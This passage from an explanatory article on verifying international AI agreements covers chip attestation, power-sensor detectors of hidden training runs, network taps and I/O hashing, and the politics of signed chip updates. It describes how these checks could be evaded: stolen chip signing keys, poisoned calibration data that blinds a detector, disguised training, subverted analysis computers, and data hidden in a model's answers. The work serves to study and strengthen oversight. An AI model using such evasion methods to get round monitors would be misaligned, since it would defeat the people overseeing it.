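If the operator extracted the chips' signing keys, as the TEE.fail team did with Intel processors, it could sign certificates for 7.2 million chip-hours of approved work and run whatever it liked. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current AI chips are unlikely to be robust. They therefore describe six layers of verification, and the chips' own features are only one of them:

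| Layer | What it could reveal if the certificates were false |
|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Nothing reliable |
| Network taps, which copy data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared job |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters, combined with reruns on trusted chips | More computation than the declared jobs need, or results that a rerun does not reproduce |
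| Whistleblower programs | Either violation, if an employee reports it |
| Interviews with staff | Either violation, if the staff's accounts conflict |
| National intelligence agencies | Either violation, through spying or intercepted messages |

Sensors look like the best backup for detecting the undeclared training job because they do not depend on the chips' keys and inspectors could add them to existing machines. They would probably not detect the altered model, since a retrained model with the same structure does almost the same arithmetic. To catch it, the inspector would have to recompute a sample of the answers users received, or find the wrong weights in the data from the taps. Tapping the fastest connections, which run between individual chips, would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data center.

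The layers that depend on people need little new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, so a large project might be hard to keep secret. A government could still give the work to a small, closely watched team. Baker and colleagues expect the number of people needed to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. This seems fair for chips and whistleblowers, but less so for taps and sensors, which would probably both send their data to secure computers for analysis. An attacker who subverted those computers could defeat both layers.

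### What exists, and what researchers have tested

*flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 if there was a concerted research effort. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated the FlexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks.

Ansari assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Three that matter here came out as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes:

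- attestation of AI workloads with TEEs;
- the verifiable claims that a FlexHEG would produce;
- remote attestation strong enough to resist a state with physical access to the chips.

Ordinary commercial attestation received a better rating, "near-term". The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and one of the reasons behind them is out of date. Ansari says confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support jobs that use several GPUs, but in 2026 Asad and Grunseid ran models on eight of NVIDIA's B200s in confidential mode. Ansari's conclusion still seems right, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips.

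Researchers have made more progress with equipment outside the chip. In November 2026, Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, answering requests or training a small language model (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Kimpson fitted a detector only to the permitted work, idling and answering requests, and set it to raise an alarm at anything that looked different, so an inspector would not have to predict how an operator might cheat.

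The detector caught all 188 episodes in which Kimpson hid training among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held, a data center with 10,000 GPUs would have about 27,000 false alarms a day.

An operator could also sabotage the recording of permitted work that the detector learns from. In one experiment, adding 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of calibration data completely stopped the detector from noticing training that ran alongside normal requests. The detector still recognized ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it with a known training job would have thought it was working. The inspector would have to supervise the recording closely.

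Kimpson compares this approach with two other studies from 2026, which used labelled examples to teach classifiers to recognize training. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98%. When training was disguised in some ways the classifiers had not seen, detection fell to between 48% and 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp and to 43% for Rahman and Tajdari. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate back to at least 98% by adding another test.

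*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes devices that hash all data entering or leaving a data center. This would create the record of real answers that an inspector needs for reruns. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. The inspector then picks hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had falsified 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random picks would have a 96% chance of including at least one falsified record.

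Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would not prevent a secret training job, but it should make it hard to send the resulting model out of the building over the network.

### A state can attack the chips it owns

The most obvious objection is that the state under inspection could tamper with its own chips, since it has laboratories and unlimited time. Ansari accepts that such a state could open a chip and edit its circuits, but argues that doing this to thousands would be too expensive. On this view, the hardware can be breakable as long as an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, much as international nuclear inspectors rely on seals and cameras.

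The argument about cost works only if inspectors expect a certificate from every chip, signed with that chip's own key. Otherwise one stolen key would be enough, as with TEE.fail. Inspectors would also have to examine a large enough random sample of devices, as an auditor does with a provider's answers.

Ansari considers a compromised factory more dangerous, because it could put the same backdoor into a whole production run. Baker and colleagues suggest removing the layers of sample chips one at a time, imaging them with an electron microscope, and comparing them with the published design. If every chip had the flaw, inspecting a few would be enough, but they list checking that a modern chip matches its design as an open problem.

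### Chips already in use

Building a FlexHEG into new chips would do nothing about the millions already installed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Replacing old chips sooner would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

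The usual alternative to designing new AI chips is to add equipment to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card, which handles a server's communication, with one that also acts as the guarantee processor. Taps and power sensors also avoid the need for new chips. These options would be quicker, but an owner could disconnect an added part more easily than one inside the chip.

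Time may also be short because governments could lose their ability to require new features in AI chips. They can do so now because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and Ansari estimates that this advantage could fade between about 2032 and 2036. Some chips would remain outside any agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves consumer GPUs to later research.

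### Power over the updates

If chips stopped working without a signed update every three months, a group of states whose approval was required could shut down a rival's data centers by refusing to sign. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that gives the producers this kind of control. Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system for controlling AI chips would have "significant potential for abuse".

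They suggest requiring several rival states to approve every rule. A chip without a current update could also fall back on a simple built-in rule, such as a limit on how many chips may work together, and certain jobs could always be allowed. But they doubt that early devices could prevent future updates from removing such protections.

Using the devices only for verification is the more convincing answer, because then nobody can switch off another country's chips. The agreement would have to hold because the states preferred it to cheating. Petrie and colleagues have a simple model in which they would, under three conditions: early detection keeps a cheater's chance of winning the AI race to 75% or less, an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the balance of power. If losing and catastrophe are both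 worth nothing, the value of cheating at those limits is

0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

compared with 1 for staying in the agreement, so a state would roughly break even. The result is very sensitive to the guesses that go into it. A government that valued victory at three times the balance of power would cheat.

### Keeping the secrets in

Inspectors need access to sensitive material to find disguised weights or rerun a job. Baker and colleagues propose doing this work in a jointly guarded computer cluster that would ideally output only a verdict. The inspector's side would supply and run the machines, while the operator's side would control the building, its cables and everyone leaving it.

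Cankaya and colleagues apply a similar idea to their network devices. A passive splitter in the optical fiber gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that it contains only the expected hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied.

Even a pass-or-fail verdict reveals one bit of information. A dishonest inspector would need 8 trillion verdicts to copy a 1 TB model, but far fewer to copy a short encryption key, which is therefore much harder to protect. The same is true when an intruder hides data in a model's answers. The operator could ask to see the tests beforehand to check that they weren't designed to extract such secrets, but that would also make it easier to prepare a model that passed them.
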